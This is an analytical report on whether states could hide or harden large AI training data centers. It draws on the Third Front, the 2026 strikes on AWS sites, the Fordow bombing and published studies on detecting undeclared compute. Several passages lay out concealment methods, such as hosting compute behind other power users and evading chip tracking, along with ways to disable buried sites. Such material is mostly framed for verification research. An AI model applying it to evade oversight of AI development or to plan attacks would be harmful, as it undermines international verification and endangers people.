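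Analysts often learned where to look from other sources. In 1965 they searched photographs of several Chinese areas for nuclear or missile work because military engineers had reportedly appeared there, according to CIA's *Search for Guided Missile/Nuclear Energy Activity, Chang-Chih, China*. Standard designs also helped analysts by showing them which features to expect. CIA's *Newly Identified SSM Deployment Area Under Construction, Te-ling-ha, China* describes a missile base in western China where they spotted caves and tunnels before the base was complete. Other Chinese launch sites had underground command posts and hardened communications, so analysts knew to expect them there. They would have no such pattern to go by when looking for a state's first underground data center.

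### What they misjudged

The Heping uranium enrichment plant is the clearest case of a Third Front site that the Americans found but misjudged. It stood on flat ground beside the Dadu River in Sichuan and began operating in June 1970. In 1972 the DIA estimated that it could produce 750 to 2,950 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. Zhang converts this to between 145,000 and 569,000 separative work units (the measure of enrichment effort), which is about 1.3 to 5 times the plant's design capacity of 110,000.

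An error of that size matters for a data center. Plants of this type typically use around 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit. At that rate, the DIA's highest figure implied a draw of about 160 megawatts, slightly more than the reference cluster's, while the real plant would have needed about 30 megawatts.

Analysts had underestimated an older plant at Lanzhou, which predates the Third Front. They had watched it since about 1959 but thought the main building was too small. In July 1963 they wrote in *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963), published by the Office of the Historian, that the plant would probably not produce weapon-grade uranium before 1966. It did so in January 1964. It was December 1964, two months after China's first nuclear test, before a U-2 with infrared sensors confirmed that the plant was running. In a February 1965 estimate published by FAS, American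 intelligence acknowledged "serious gaps" in its information on the Chinese program.

There were also false alarms. An estimate held by the National Security Archive describes a suspected plutonium reactor of 30 to 40 megawatts at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. But Zhang's history, based on newer Chinese sources, lists military plutonium production only at Jiuquan and Guangyuan.

Outsiders also underestimated the power of those two reactors, assuming a design power of about 250 megawatts each. Chinese publications later reported 600. The cooling equipment was a poor guide to the reactors' power. Zhang calculates from satellite images that Jiuquan's six cooling towers could have served a reactor of between 84 and 840 megawatts. Guangyuan had no cooling towers because it took cooling water from a river and returned it warm.

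### Where the record is silent

The public record doesn't show whether the United States knew about Plant 816 while soldiers were digging it. The Office of the Historian's *China's Strategic Attack Programs* (1974) mentions that China was building facilities to produce nuclear materials, but doesn't name them. These could be Plant 816, the reprocessing plant at Guangyuan that started up in 1976, or something else. The published version leaves out the detailed discussion, and censors removed a paragraph of more than 18 lines from the part on how Chinese forces would survive an attack.

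The sites that analysts missed are even harder to list. One underground command center in the hills near Beijing dates from the 1950s, but construction revealed its entrance to American satellites only in 1984, according to Unredacted's *Locations of Chinese Underground Command Centers Revealed* (2012). This was a military bunker outside the Third Front, and analysts may have suspected its existence earlier, but the case suggests that a finished site could stay hidden for decades until construction resumed.

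The surviving reports therefore indicate that American analysts could find large plants in the mountains and often identify them when the industry had distinctive buildings. But the reports are not enough to calculate what fraction of Third Front sites the analysts found.

### Waste or development

Meyskens calls the Third Front the most expensive industrial campaign of the Mao era. The book's introduction gives the cost as 20.5 billion yuan, almost certainly a misprint for about 205 billion, because Meyskens also writes there that the campaign cost more than the First Five-Year Plan and the Great Leap Forward combined.

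Much of the Third Front spending produced very little. Naughton writes in *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years* that many plants produced nothing, while others assembled tiny batches almost by hand. China's best car workers competed for places at the No. 2 Auto Works, which planners spread among several mountain valleys in Hubei. The plant made very few trucks there and eventually moved to Wuhan. Naughton reports in the earlier article that the Jiuquan steelworks made 620,000 tons of pig iron in 1985 but only 5,900 tons of steel. At a bearing factory in Gansu, the local water turned out to be contaminated, so trucks had to bring in drinking water.

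Railroads were supposed to connect the new industries. According to *Third Front Railroads*, the Party used masses of workers to make up for its lack of capital. Building the line from Chengdu to Kunming killed 2,100 workers, and engineers later abandoned about a quarter of the original route.

Historians disagree about whether the Third Front was a waste. Naughton argued in 1988 that the campaign did more lasting economic damage than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution, and in 2024 that it never brought any concrete military benefit. The Chinese historian Chen Donglin treats it as insurance, arguing that ignoring even a small chance of war would have gambled with the nation's fate. Meyskens points out that without the campaign, the interior would probably have had less industry and the gap between regions would have been wider.

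These arguments partly address different things. Naughton has the better case on the factories, because so many of them later moved to cities, but some of the transport links and skills lasted. For example, an electronics complex hidden in the mountains of Guizhou struggled there, then moved many of its firms to the suburbs of the provincial capital and opened branches in Shenzhen. Its successor still makes military electronics.

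### How far the comparison holds

Plant 816 is strong evidence that a large cluster would fit underground, but weaker evidence that the digging must take decades. The soldiers averaged about 190,000 cubic meters a year, and at that pace they would have dug the reference cluster's halls in ten months and the whole site in just over two years.

Hiding the digging at Plant 816 would be much harder now. American satellites of the 1960s dropped their film to Earth in capsules, and the last mission of the main early program, CORONA, flew in May 1972, according to the National Security Archive. Fog could therefore hide a site for much longer than it can today, when satellites provide daily images and radar works through fog. The rock from Plant 816 would have made a heap 10 meters high covering about 23 hectares. Hundreds of other projects in the same mountains also provided cover, as China's many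 road and rail tunnels do today.

The Third Front provides little evidence about hiding power use and heat, because Plant 816 never ran and the plants that did run were on the surface. Those plants still needed rivers and power lines. Local governments worked intensively on the grid for Plant 827 before construction started, and a data center would need similar preparations.

A site's purpose is still hard to establish from above. The Institute for Science and International Security's *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* calls the reactor at Guangyuan "an enigma" and finds signs that it may have operated recently, while Zhang believes it closed in the 1980s. *Deep in China's Mountains, a Nuclear Revival Takes Shape* (2026) reports that satellites have recorded expansion at Chinese nuclear weapons sites, but experts still debate its exact purpose. An underground cluster would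 resemble Tomlinson's titanium plants more than a steel mill, because its most distinctive equipment would be indoors.

Secrecy about the Third Front as a whole lasted a long time. The phrase first appeared in the *People's Daily* in January 1978, at the end of an article about a factory fire. Meyskens writes that most people could not have said anything about the Third Front, and that those who knew of it would probably have pretended not to. Naughton says that everyone knew the general story. Both could be right, since a worker could know that factories were moving into the mountains without knowing the program's name or where the other sites were.

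The Third Front became easier to uncover once China relaxed its secrecy rules. In 1982, Naughton copied every mention of a Third Front firm he found in a Wuhan university library onto index cards, and the hundred-plus cards gave him enough material for the first article on the campaign. Far more Chinese records are online today, although the government can still restrict them. On the other hand, the reference cluster would need about 200 permanent staff, whereas Plant 816 involved more than 60,000 people.

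The biggest difference between a Third Front factory and a hidden data center is how quickly the hardware becomes outdated. Factory machinery can stay useful for decades, but at the current pace, more than ten generations of AI chips would come out in 17 years, the time between the first digging at Plant 816 and its cancellation. The data center's operators would have to hide each delivery of replacement chips.

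Tomlinson reports that China bought whole industrial plants abroad without telling the suppliers where they would go. It also refused to let foreign technicians install them, so it often lost the guarantees. A state could do the same with imported accelerators, but it would have to repair them without the manufacturer's help. Making the chips at home would avoid this problem, though the state would still have to move them from the factory to the mountain.

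The economic failures of the Third Front are less relevant to computing, because its mountain factories had to haul ore, coal and parts over bad roads, while an AI cluster ships almost nothing. Spreading a project among several valleys would still make training less efficient.

Although Chinese leaders feared a Soviet strike on their nuclear plants in 1969, they built the backup they urgently needed on the surface, because excavating the mountain for Plant 816 would have taken too long. A government racing to train an AI system might well do the same, unless it already had a suitable cavern.

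China already has large underground rooms from the Third Front, and satellites can't detect digging that finished decades ago. Plant 816 would be a poor choice for a hidden data center because its location is public, although visitors in 2010 could see less than 10 percent of it. A less famous tunnel from the same period would spare the builders most of the excavation, but they would still have to supply power and cooling.

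## Protecting a site whose location is known

A government can also give up on secrecy and try to make its data center hard to destroy. Rivals would then know where the site was, but might be unable to shut it down.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. Early on March 1, drones hit two of Amazon's cloud computing (Amazon Web Services, or AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* calls this possibly the first time anyone had targeted data centers in a war, and lists banking, payments and food delivery among the services that failed. About 60 AWS services went down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian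 Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that firefighting caused water damage (Chan, *Iran’s revenge*, 2026). The sites had guards, fences and cameras, which can keep out intruders but can't stop missiles. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

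Bahrain suffered most. Nearby drone activity disrupted service there again later in March, though AWS didn't confirm a direct hit, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). In April AWS lost a second "availability zone", a group of data centers some distance from the others, and the whole Bahrain region went offline. On July 21 the Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. CNBC couldn't verify the claim, according to Nicol-Schwarz and Lim's *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026).

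On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what the company's backup arrangements could withstand. Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere.

These were ordinary commercial buildings, so how easily drones damaged them is little guide to how a bunker would fare. The near miss that was enough to cause damage in Bahrain is more relevant, as is the harm done by power loss and by water used to fight fires. The customers who recovered did so because they had copies of their data elsewhere. Copies can also protect a state's finished model, but not a cluster of 100,000 chips.

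### Plans for buried computing

The UAE is revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi because of the war, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that a network of smaller, hardened sites will replace the single ten-square-mile campus. The UAE may also move the project underground, along with other infrastructure, according to *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026).

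Burying all five gigawatts of the UAE's data centers would require digging out about 13 million cubic meters, nearly nine times the volume of China's Plant 816. This assumes 33 reference clusters at 400,000 cubic meters each. The UAE will more likely bury a small part and rely on distance between sites to protect the rest.

Two companies in the United States hope to sell buried data centers to the military. Traysar makes underground machines, and Armada makes data centers in transportable modules. ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026) describes their plan to use Traysar's truck-mounted drilling rig, Terminus, to put Armada's modules underground. Armada's largest module draws 10 megawatts, and the next largest draws 1.77. The companies want to link many sites so that no critical task depends on a single one.

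Their partnership is still exploratory, and its modules are small. The reference cluster would need 15 of the largest. The modules would suit a base that needs to run a trained model under attack better than a government that wants to train a new one. The US Navy has tried using mobility for protection instead, putting a smaller Armada data center aboard a warship, according to The Washington Times (2026).

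Traysar also sells machines for breaking into enemy tunnels. The company says in a press release, *Traysar Raises $25M Seed, Emerges from Stealth at Reindustrialize* (COTS Journal, 2026), that the United States can't reliably strike deeply buried sites and can't afford to keep them disabled. Traysar has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the bombing of Fordow lends it some support.

### What the rock stops

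Overburden protects a site by stopping a weapon before it reaches the rooms and by spreading out the shock of the explosion. A few meters of reinforced concrete and earth should stop most attack drones, whose warheads typically weigh tens of kilograms. Much deeper rock is useful mainly against bombs that penetrate the ground before exploding.

C. W. Young of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, fitted a formula to the results of penetration tests:

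depth = 0.000018 × S × N × (mass ÷ cross-section)^0.7 × (speed − 30.5),

in meters, kilograms and seconds. S describes how easily the ground gives way, and is about 1 for hard rock and 10 for fairly soft soil. N depends on the shape of the bomb's nose and is usually close to 1.

The largest American penetrating bomb, the GBU-57, weighs about 13,600 kilograms and is 0.8 meters wide. If it hits the ground at 305 meters per second and N is 1.1, the formula gives a depth of about 69 meters in soft soil but only 7 in hard rock. The 60 meters that news reports often give therefore probably applies to soil or very weak rock. The explosion does damage beyond the point where the bomb stops, and a second bomb can follow the first into the same hole, but 100 meters of good rock is still very hard to get through.

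Shock can break equipment even if the room around it stays intact. For this reason, the buildings inside the rock at the Cheyenne Mountain command center stand on more than 1,300 steel springs. An underground cluster could use similar mounts and put flexible joints in its cooling pipes.

### The bombing of Fordow

Fordow, the Iranian enrichment plant that took about four years to discover, became public knowledge in 2009. Most estimates put it under 80 to 90 meters of rock. Early on June 22, 2025, seven American B-2 bombers dropped 12 GBU-57s on it and two more on the enrichment plant at Natanz.

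General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained four days later that the crews had aimed at two ventilation shafts instead of trying to break through the full thickness of the mountain. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete shortly before the attack. Caine said the first bomb at each shaft removed the cover, the next four went down the shaft and exploded inside, and the sixth was a reserve in case one of the others failed. American specialists had studied the site for 15 years to prepare for such an attack.

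Officials disagreed about the result:

- President Trump said on the night of the attack that Iran's enrichment facilities had been "completely and totally obliterated".
- An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked to the press, put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months. The agency had low confidence in it.
- John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, said that several key facilities would take years to rebuild.
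- Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that the centrifuges at Fordow were no longer working, but also that Iran could be enriching uranium again somewhere within months.
- The Pentagon estimated in early July that the program had lost one to two years, probably closer to two.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Grossi's two statements are compatible, since Iran could lose every centrifuge at Fordow and still have others, or the parts to make them. He based the first statement on the power of the bombs and centrifuges' sensitivity to vibration, because inspectors hadn't been inside. The leaked assessment was also only a few days old. The evidence that the attack stopped Fordow is fairly strong, but how long it delayed the whole program is much less certain.

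Satellites could watch for waste heat from a bombed data center, which would make it easier for an attacker to check whether it was running again. But chips tolerate vibration better than high-speed centrifuges do, so a distant explosion might do less lasting damage.

### Stopping a cluster without reaching it

Fordow's ventilation shafts were a weak point because the plant needed air. A data center depends on the surface more than most bunkers do, because it must bring in large amounts of power and remove large amounts of heat.

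An attacker can cut off a buried plant's electricity by hitting equipment above ground. Israel did this at Natanz on June 13, 2025, nine days before the American attack, when it destroyed the plant's substation and backup generators. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said soon afterward that there was no sign of a hit on the underground hall, but that the power cut might have damaged the centrifuges there. The IAEA later found signs of direct hits on the hall, so nobody outside Iran knows how much damage the power cut did by itself.

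| Weak point | Effect of losing it | Possible protection | What the protection adds to the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | Computing stops unless generators take over | Second line, underground generators, spare transformers | Another line, or air intakes and exhausts |
| Cooling | Chips shut down within minutes | Second water intake, underground reservoir | Another intake and outlet, or more spoil |
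| Air shafts | Staff and generators lose air, and blast can enter | Bends, blast valves, concrete covers | Heavy structures on the hillside |
| Entrances | Computing can continue, but staff and spare parts can't get in or out | Several entrances, blast doors | More roads and tunnel mouths |

Cooling is probably the hardest of these to replace from inside. Without its outside supply, the reference cluster would need about 6,500 cubic meters of stored water for each hour it ran, if the water warmed by 20 °C. A day's supply would take up 155,000 cubic meters, almost the volume of the computing halls. Fuel is easier to store, because diesel for the 29-day training run would fill only 26,000 cubic meters.

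The type of cooling also affects how exposed the rooms are. Air cooling needs large openings, and a bomb or its blast could enter through any of them. A water pipe is a much smaller target, though the pumping station and outfall would still be exposed.

A training run can continue from its last saved copy, so attacks that shut the cluster down for three days in every seven would stretch a 29-day run to only about 51 days. To stop the project completely, an attacker would have to keep attacking or hit something that takes a long time to replace, such as large transformers if the owner has no spares underground.

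### Threats against AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that vulnerability of this kind could keep the peace. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

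Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that one state's AI project could endanger other states. If the project succeeded, the state might be able to dominate its rivals, and if it lost control of the AI, everyone might suffer. Rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait. Since AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, a state that expects this response has little to gain from racing ahead. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

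In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to escalate in steps. Spying comes first, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a training run. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants come next. After that, leaders might consider bombing data centers, though the three think this would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, a state could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

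An obvious objection is that a state could bury its data center and ignore the threat. An attack makes sense to a rival only if

chance of success × harm prevented > cost of attacking,

where the cost includes retaliation. Suppose a government expects a rival's project to do it 100 units of harm, and an attack to cost it 30. It would attack a surface site if it had an 80 percent chance of success, but not a deep one if the chance fell to 20 percent. The owner of the deep site can make the same calculation and carry on.

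Only one step on the three men's list requires getting a bomb through rock, so hardening a site does little against the others. The computer worm Stuxnet is the best precedent for these other steps. By about 2010 it had probably destroyed some 1,000 centrifuges in the underground halls at Natanz, although the plant's control systems weren't connected to the internet. Insiders can reach a computer under 100 meters of granite as easily as one in a warehouse. The last step is a threat against the state as a whole, so hardening one site doesn't reduce it.

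This answers the claim that burial makes a project safe, but not the claim that it weakens deterrence. Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program without stopping it. Rivals may not believe a threat to attack power plants or cities, because that would have much worse consequences than bombing an isolated data center. Burial might also protect an American cluster from China much better than a Chinese one from the United States, because only the United States is known to have used a conventional bomb as heavy as the GBU-57 against a buried site.

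A bunker is also easier to destroy while it is being built, which gives a rival a reason to attack before it is finished, though the rival may still hold back. In 2012 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defense minister, warned that the Fordow enrichment plant would soon put Iran's nuclear program in a "zone of immunity" from Israeli attack. Israel held back, and the United States bombed the plant 13 years later.

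Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. This only helps if everyone knows where the data centers are. A secret site would undermine their deterrence scheme more than a hardened one would, because rivals can't threaten a project they haven't found.

### Protection or concealment

Digging deeper does little by itself to expose a site. At a 10 percent slope, going 100 meters deeper takes an extra kilometer of tunnel, which adds about 3,600 truckloads of rock to the 30,000 from the whole reference site. Visible defenses do more to expose a site, as the anti-aircraft battery at Fordow did.

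Spare connections have the same drawback. Suppose any one cooling outlet can cool the whole cluster, and each has a 50 percent chance of surviving an attack and a 10 percent chance per year of attracting an analyst's attention. Having four outlets instead of one reduces the chance of losing all cooling in an attack from 50 percent to about 6 percent, if the outlets survive or fail independently. But it also raises the chance that an analyst notices at least one of them in a given year from 10 to 34 percent.

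Governments have usually put either secrecy or physical protection first. The United States relied on secrecy to protect the Greenbrier bunker and on granite to protect Cheyenne Mountain. Iran tried to have both at Fordow, but the secret got out before the plant opened. The rock then protected the plant for almost 16 years.

A state could hide its site first and add defenses only after a rival found it. It could bring in air defenses and spare transformers fairly quickly, but it couldn't easily add depth, so it would have to choose a deep site from the start. An old mine would provide the depth, but satellite images could show work to strengthen the shafts.

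## What published studies say about finding hidden AI data centers

Only a few researchers have estimated how easily outsiders could find an AI data center that its owner wants to hide. Most of them write about agreements to limit AI. The strongest evidence is about ordinary above-ground buildings.

### How large a site has to be

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders could find most facilities with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, if the owners made no effort to hide them. The main clue is the cooling equipment. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and they are normally found at large buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings over 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. Because 10,000 H100-equivalents need only 2,000 square meters of space, a row of cooling towers beside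 a building that size looks unusual.

Smaller sites lack this clue. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

The 10-megawatt threshold is based on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites, because a program that recognized half of them would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time.

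The perfect score above 10 megawatts has a similar limitation. A program that recognizes all of n sites could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3 ÷ n, so a perfect score on 30 sites is consistent with missing one in ten. The score also leaves out false alarms, which matter a great deal when searching a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study can show detection is possible at this scale but can't establish the smallest site that anyone could find.

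A fixed threshold in megawatts also allows more computing as chips improve. With the recent Nvidia chips at large American sites, 10 megawatts supports about 11,000 to 12,000 H100-equivalents. At the ratio of computing to power projected for Microsoft's site in Narvik, Norway, it would support about 29,000.

Recognizing a data center in an image is easier than finding it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or existing databases, and that many data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of AI computing. Clymer's program began to succeed at a tenth of that size, but it started with an image of the right place, whereas Epoch AI often needs a document such as a building permit to learn where to look.

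### Why surface tests tell little about burial

Clymer's program recognizes buildings and the equipment around them, and an underground site may have neither. The Lefdal mine in Norway runs at about 40 megawatts, four times the threshold, but its entrance looks like a doorway in a rock face and its cooling water comes from a fjord. The program's success with surface buildings is no reason to expect it to flag such a site.

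Koopmanschap and Barten treat deliberate concealment separately and conclude that outsiders can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They reached this conclusion by judgment rather than calculation, and say it carries large uncertainty. The reference cluster is at the top of their range.

Koopmanschap and Barten also suggest that the largest possible hidden cluster would have roughly a million leading AI chips. Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million such chips produced worldwide to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million untraced.

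This limit is less reliable than it looks, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. A state could order a well-known company to hand over some of its chips, and the records would still list them as traced. Even if the limit holds, it allows for ten reference clusters.

### Under water, underground or in a factory

Teague and colleagues think someone hiding a large cluster would be less likely to put it underwater than underground or in a data center disguised as an ordinary industrial building.

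They argue in detail against the underwater option. A cluster of 150 to 200 megawatts would need 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 megawatts each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. The pods would need pressure hulls similar to those of full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the heavy power cables. Analysts can watch the shipyards from space and track the ships by their radio transponders.

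A finished underwater site would be harder to find. Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away. Territorial waters extend 22 kilometers from the coast, so a foreign navy would probably have to place its microphones inside that limit. They therefore expect such a project to be discovered during construction or repairs.

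Teague and colleagues argue much more briefly for the other two options. An underground site is easier to maintain than an underwater one, and its owner could pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering. A disguised factory is easier still, because its deliveries and staff attract no attention and there is little unusual construction to see. They concede that both might be easier to detect than an underwater site once they are running.

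They analyzed underground sites in less detail, so their ranking is good evidence against seabed sites but weak evidence about sites inside mountains. For example, they assume an underground site could generate its own power off the grid, but generating 150 megawatts would be hard to hide. A data center disguised as a factory avoids this problem because a factory has an ordinary reason to use a lot of electricity.

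### Hiding behind another customer's meter

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a covert network of "islands" in the United States, each of which draws its power through the connection of a larger electricity user, its host. The host must use on average more than five times as much power as the island. An island of 20,000 chips needs about 30 megawatts, so its host must use more than 150 megawatts. Data centers and cryptocurrency mines don't count as hosts, because under the assumed treaty their owners would already have declared them.

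Five such islands would equal the reference cluster. The study estimates how many randomly chosen hosts inspectors would have to visit for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one island. If inspectors always recognize an island when they visit its host, the share of hosts they need to visit is approximately

share = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of islands).

Inspectors would have to visit 95 percent of the possible hosts if there were a single 150-megawatt island, though few industrial sites use the 750 megawatts needed to hide one that large. With five islands, they would have to visit 45 percent. With 20 islands of 5,000 chips each, the share falls to 14 percent, but smaller islands can be hidden at sites that use less power, so there are many more possible hosts. A large working mine could also be a host, which would combine this method with burial.

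*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* assumes the covert project has two years to finish its training run, because covert computing loses value over time. Inspectors who took two years would be far too late to stop a month-long run.

The target of 95 percent is a political choice. A rational government cheats only if

chance of being caught × penalty < chance of escaping × gain.

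If the chance of detection is 95 percent, cheating is worthwhile only when the gain is more than 19 times the penalty, whereas at 50 percent the gain only has to exceed the penalty. A government that expected advanced AI to make it dominant might accept a very high chance of being caught.

### What verifiers would rely on

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart rate the feasibility of many verification methods. They rate satellite images, human sources and financial intelligence "high" and estimate that each would take less than a year to set up. A high rating means that a method faces no major technical obstacle, but it could still miss a hidden site. The ratings assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them.

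Baker and colleagues are more skeptical of searching for buildings. They treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. They give a larger role to whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services.

Koopmanschap and Barten checked which methods appear in eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. The table combines their count with the other two teams' views.

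| Method | Proposals that include it | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 6 of 8 | Ready to use, but unlikely to distinguish AI from other data centers | A supplement that a state could evade |
| Geophysical sensing | 1 of 8 | Could make secret digging less likely | Not among their methods |
| Power data | 5 of 8 | Could reveal large sites, but not clusters of 5,000 chips | Electricity has too many other uses |
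| Whistleblowers | 5 of 8 | Likely to be effective | Ready to use, but effectiveness unclear |
| Inspections at short notice | 6 of 8 | Possible now, if states grant access | Need a suspect site first |

Geophysical sensing is the method best suited to underground sites, yet only Scher and Thiergart propose it, perhaps partly because the sensors work only at close range. Koopmanschap and Barten add that an owner could defeat seismic sensors by damping the machines' vibration.

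In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues include every method in the table except geophysical sensing, but they expect only limited results from methods that work without the other state's cooperation. Satellites and spies can reveal roughly what a rival is investing in computing and power, but not reliably what its computers are doing. Harack and colleagues conclude that states couldn't verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Most of that effort would go into equipment for declared sites, which wouldn't help find undeclared ones.

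Inspectors could still prevent a state from hiding chips inside a declared site. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of nuclear plants during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI data centers. These checks would be particularly useful in a mine, where a state could declare one level and put more chips on another.

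### The case for tracking chips

Several of these researchers would rather track chips than search for buildings. Scher and Thiergart worry that a government could divide a training run among many small sites, which it could easily afford even if using 20 sites raised the cost by 30 percent. Most data centers also have nothing to do with AI, and some handle state secrets, so inspecting them all would be slow and politically difficult. Chip supply is much easier to monitor, because fewer than 20 plants make the chips and a single company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines those plants need. A record of a missing shipment is equally useful whether the chips went to an underground site or an ordinary warehouse.

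The weakness of this approach is the number of chips that already exist. The reference cluster would need about 40,000 of the chips used in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, or 0.2 percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. Records covering 99.8 percent of all chips could therefore still miss a cluster of this size.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if verifiers could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. A state that expected such an agreement would have a strong incentive to hide chips beforehand. It could hardly make more in secret, because a covert factory for advanced chips is infeasible today and would be easier to find than the data center it supplied.

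### Where the estimates differ

Much of the apparent disagreement about detectable size comes from different assumptions.

| Source | Size | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents | Nobody hides the site | Mostly detectable |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents | The owner hides it | Can't be ruled out |
| Scher and Thiergart | More than 50,000 chips | A well-funded state hides it | Detection may work, but tracking chips is more reliable |
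| Epoch AI | Under 100 MW | Public sources only | Some sites escape notice |

The studies disagree more about informants. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work, while Baker and colleagues think their success depends partly on how many people are involved. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each person had an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of revealing a secret project, the yearly chance of a leak would be 25 percent for the smaller group and 71 percent for the larger. But most of these people could work on a model without knowing where the chips were, and Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people such a project needs.

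They also differ on how hard it is to hide a building. Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide a cluster of 5,000 chips fairly easily. Baker and colleagues argue that going underground would probably cost more and require more accomplices, which gives whistleblowers and spies more chances. Both points are reasonable, but neither team estimates how many extra people a tunnel would involve. The number could be small for a state with a suitable mine.

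Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from two kinds of missing evidence. The first is evidence on how efficiently developers can train a leading model across many distant sites. Scher and Thiergart expect the efficiency losses to be tolerable, and Harack and colleagues assume the same as a worst case. If the losses are too large, verifiers can ignore small sites and concentrate on large ones, where every detection method works better. Developers could test this by experiment.

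Published studies also don't show how often searchers find sites that somebody has tried to hide. Intelligence services may know, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their abilities are hard to judge from public information. Researchers could measure the effect of burial alone by asking analysts who have never heard of the underground Lefdal facility to search the Norwegian coast for a 40-megawatt data center.
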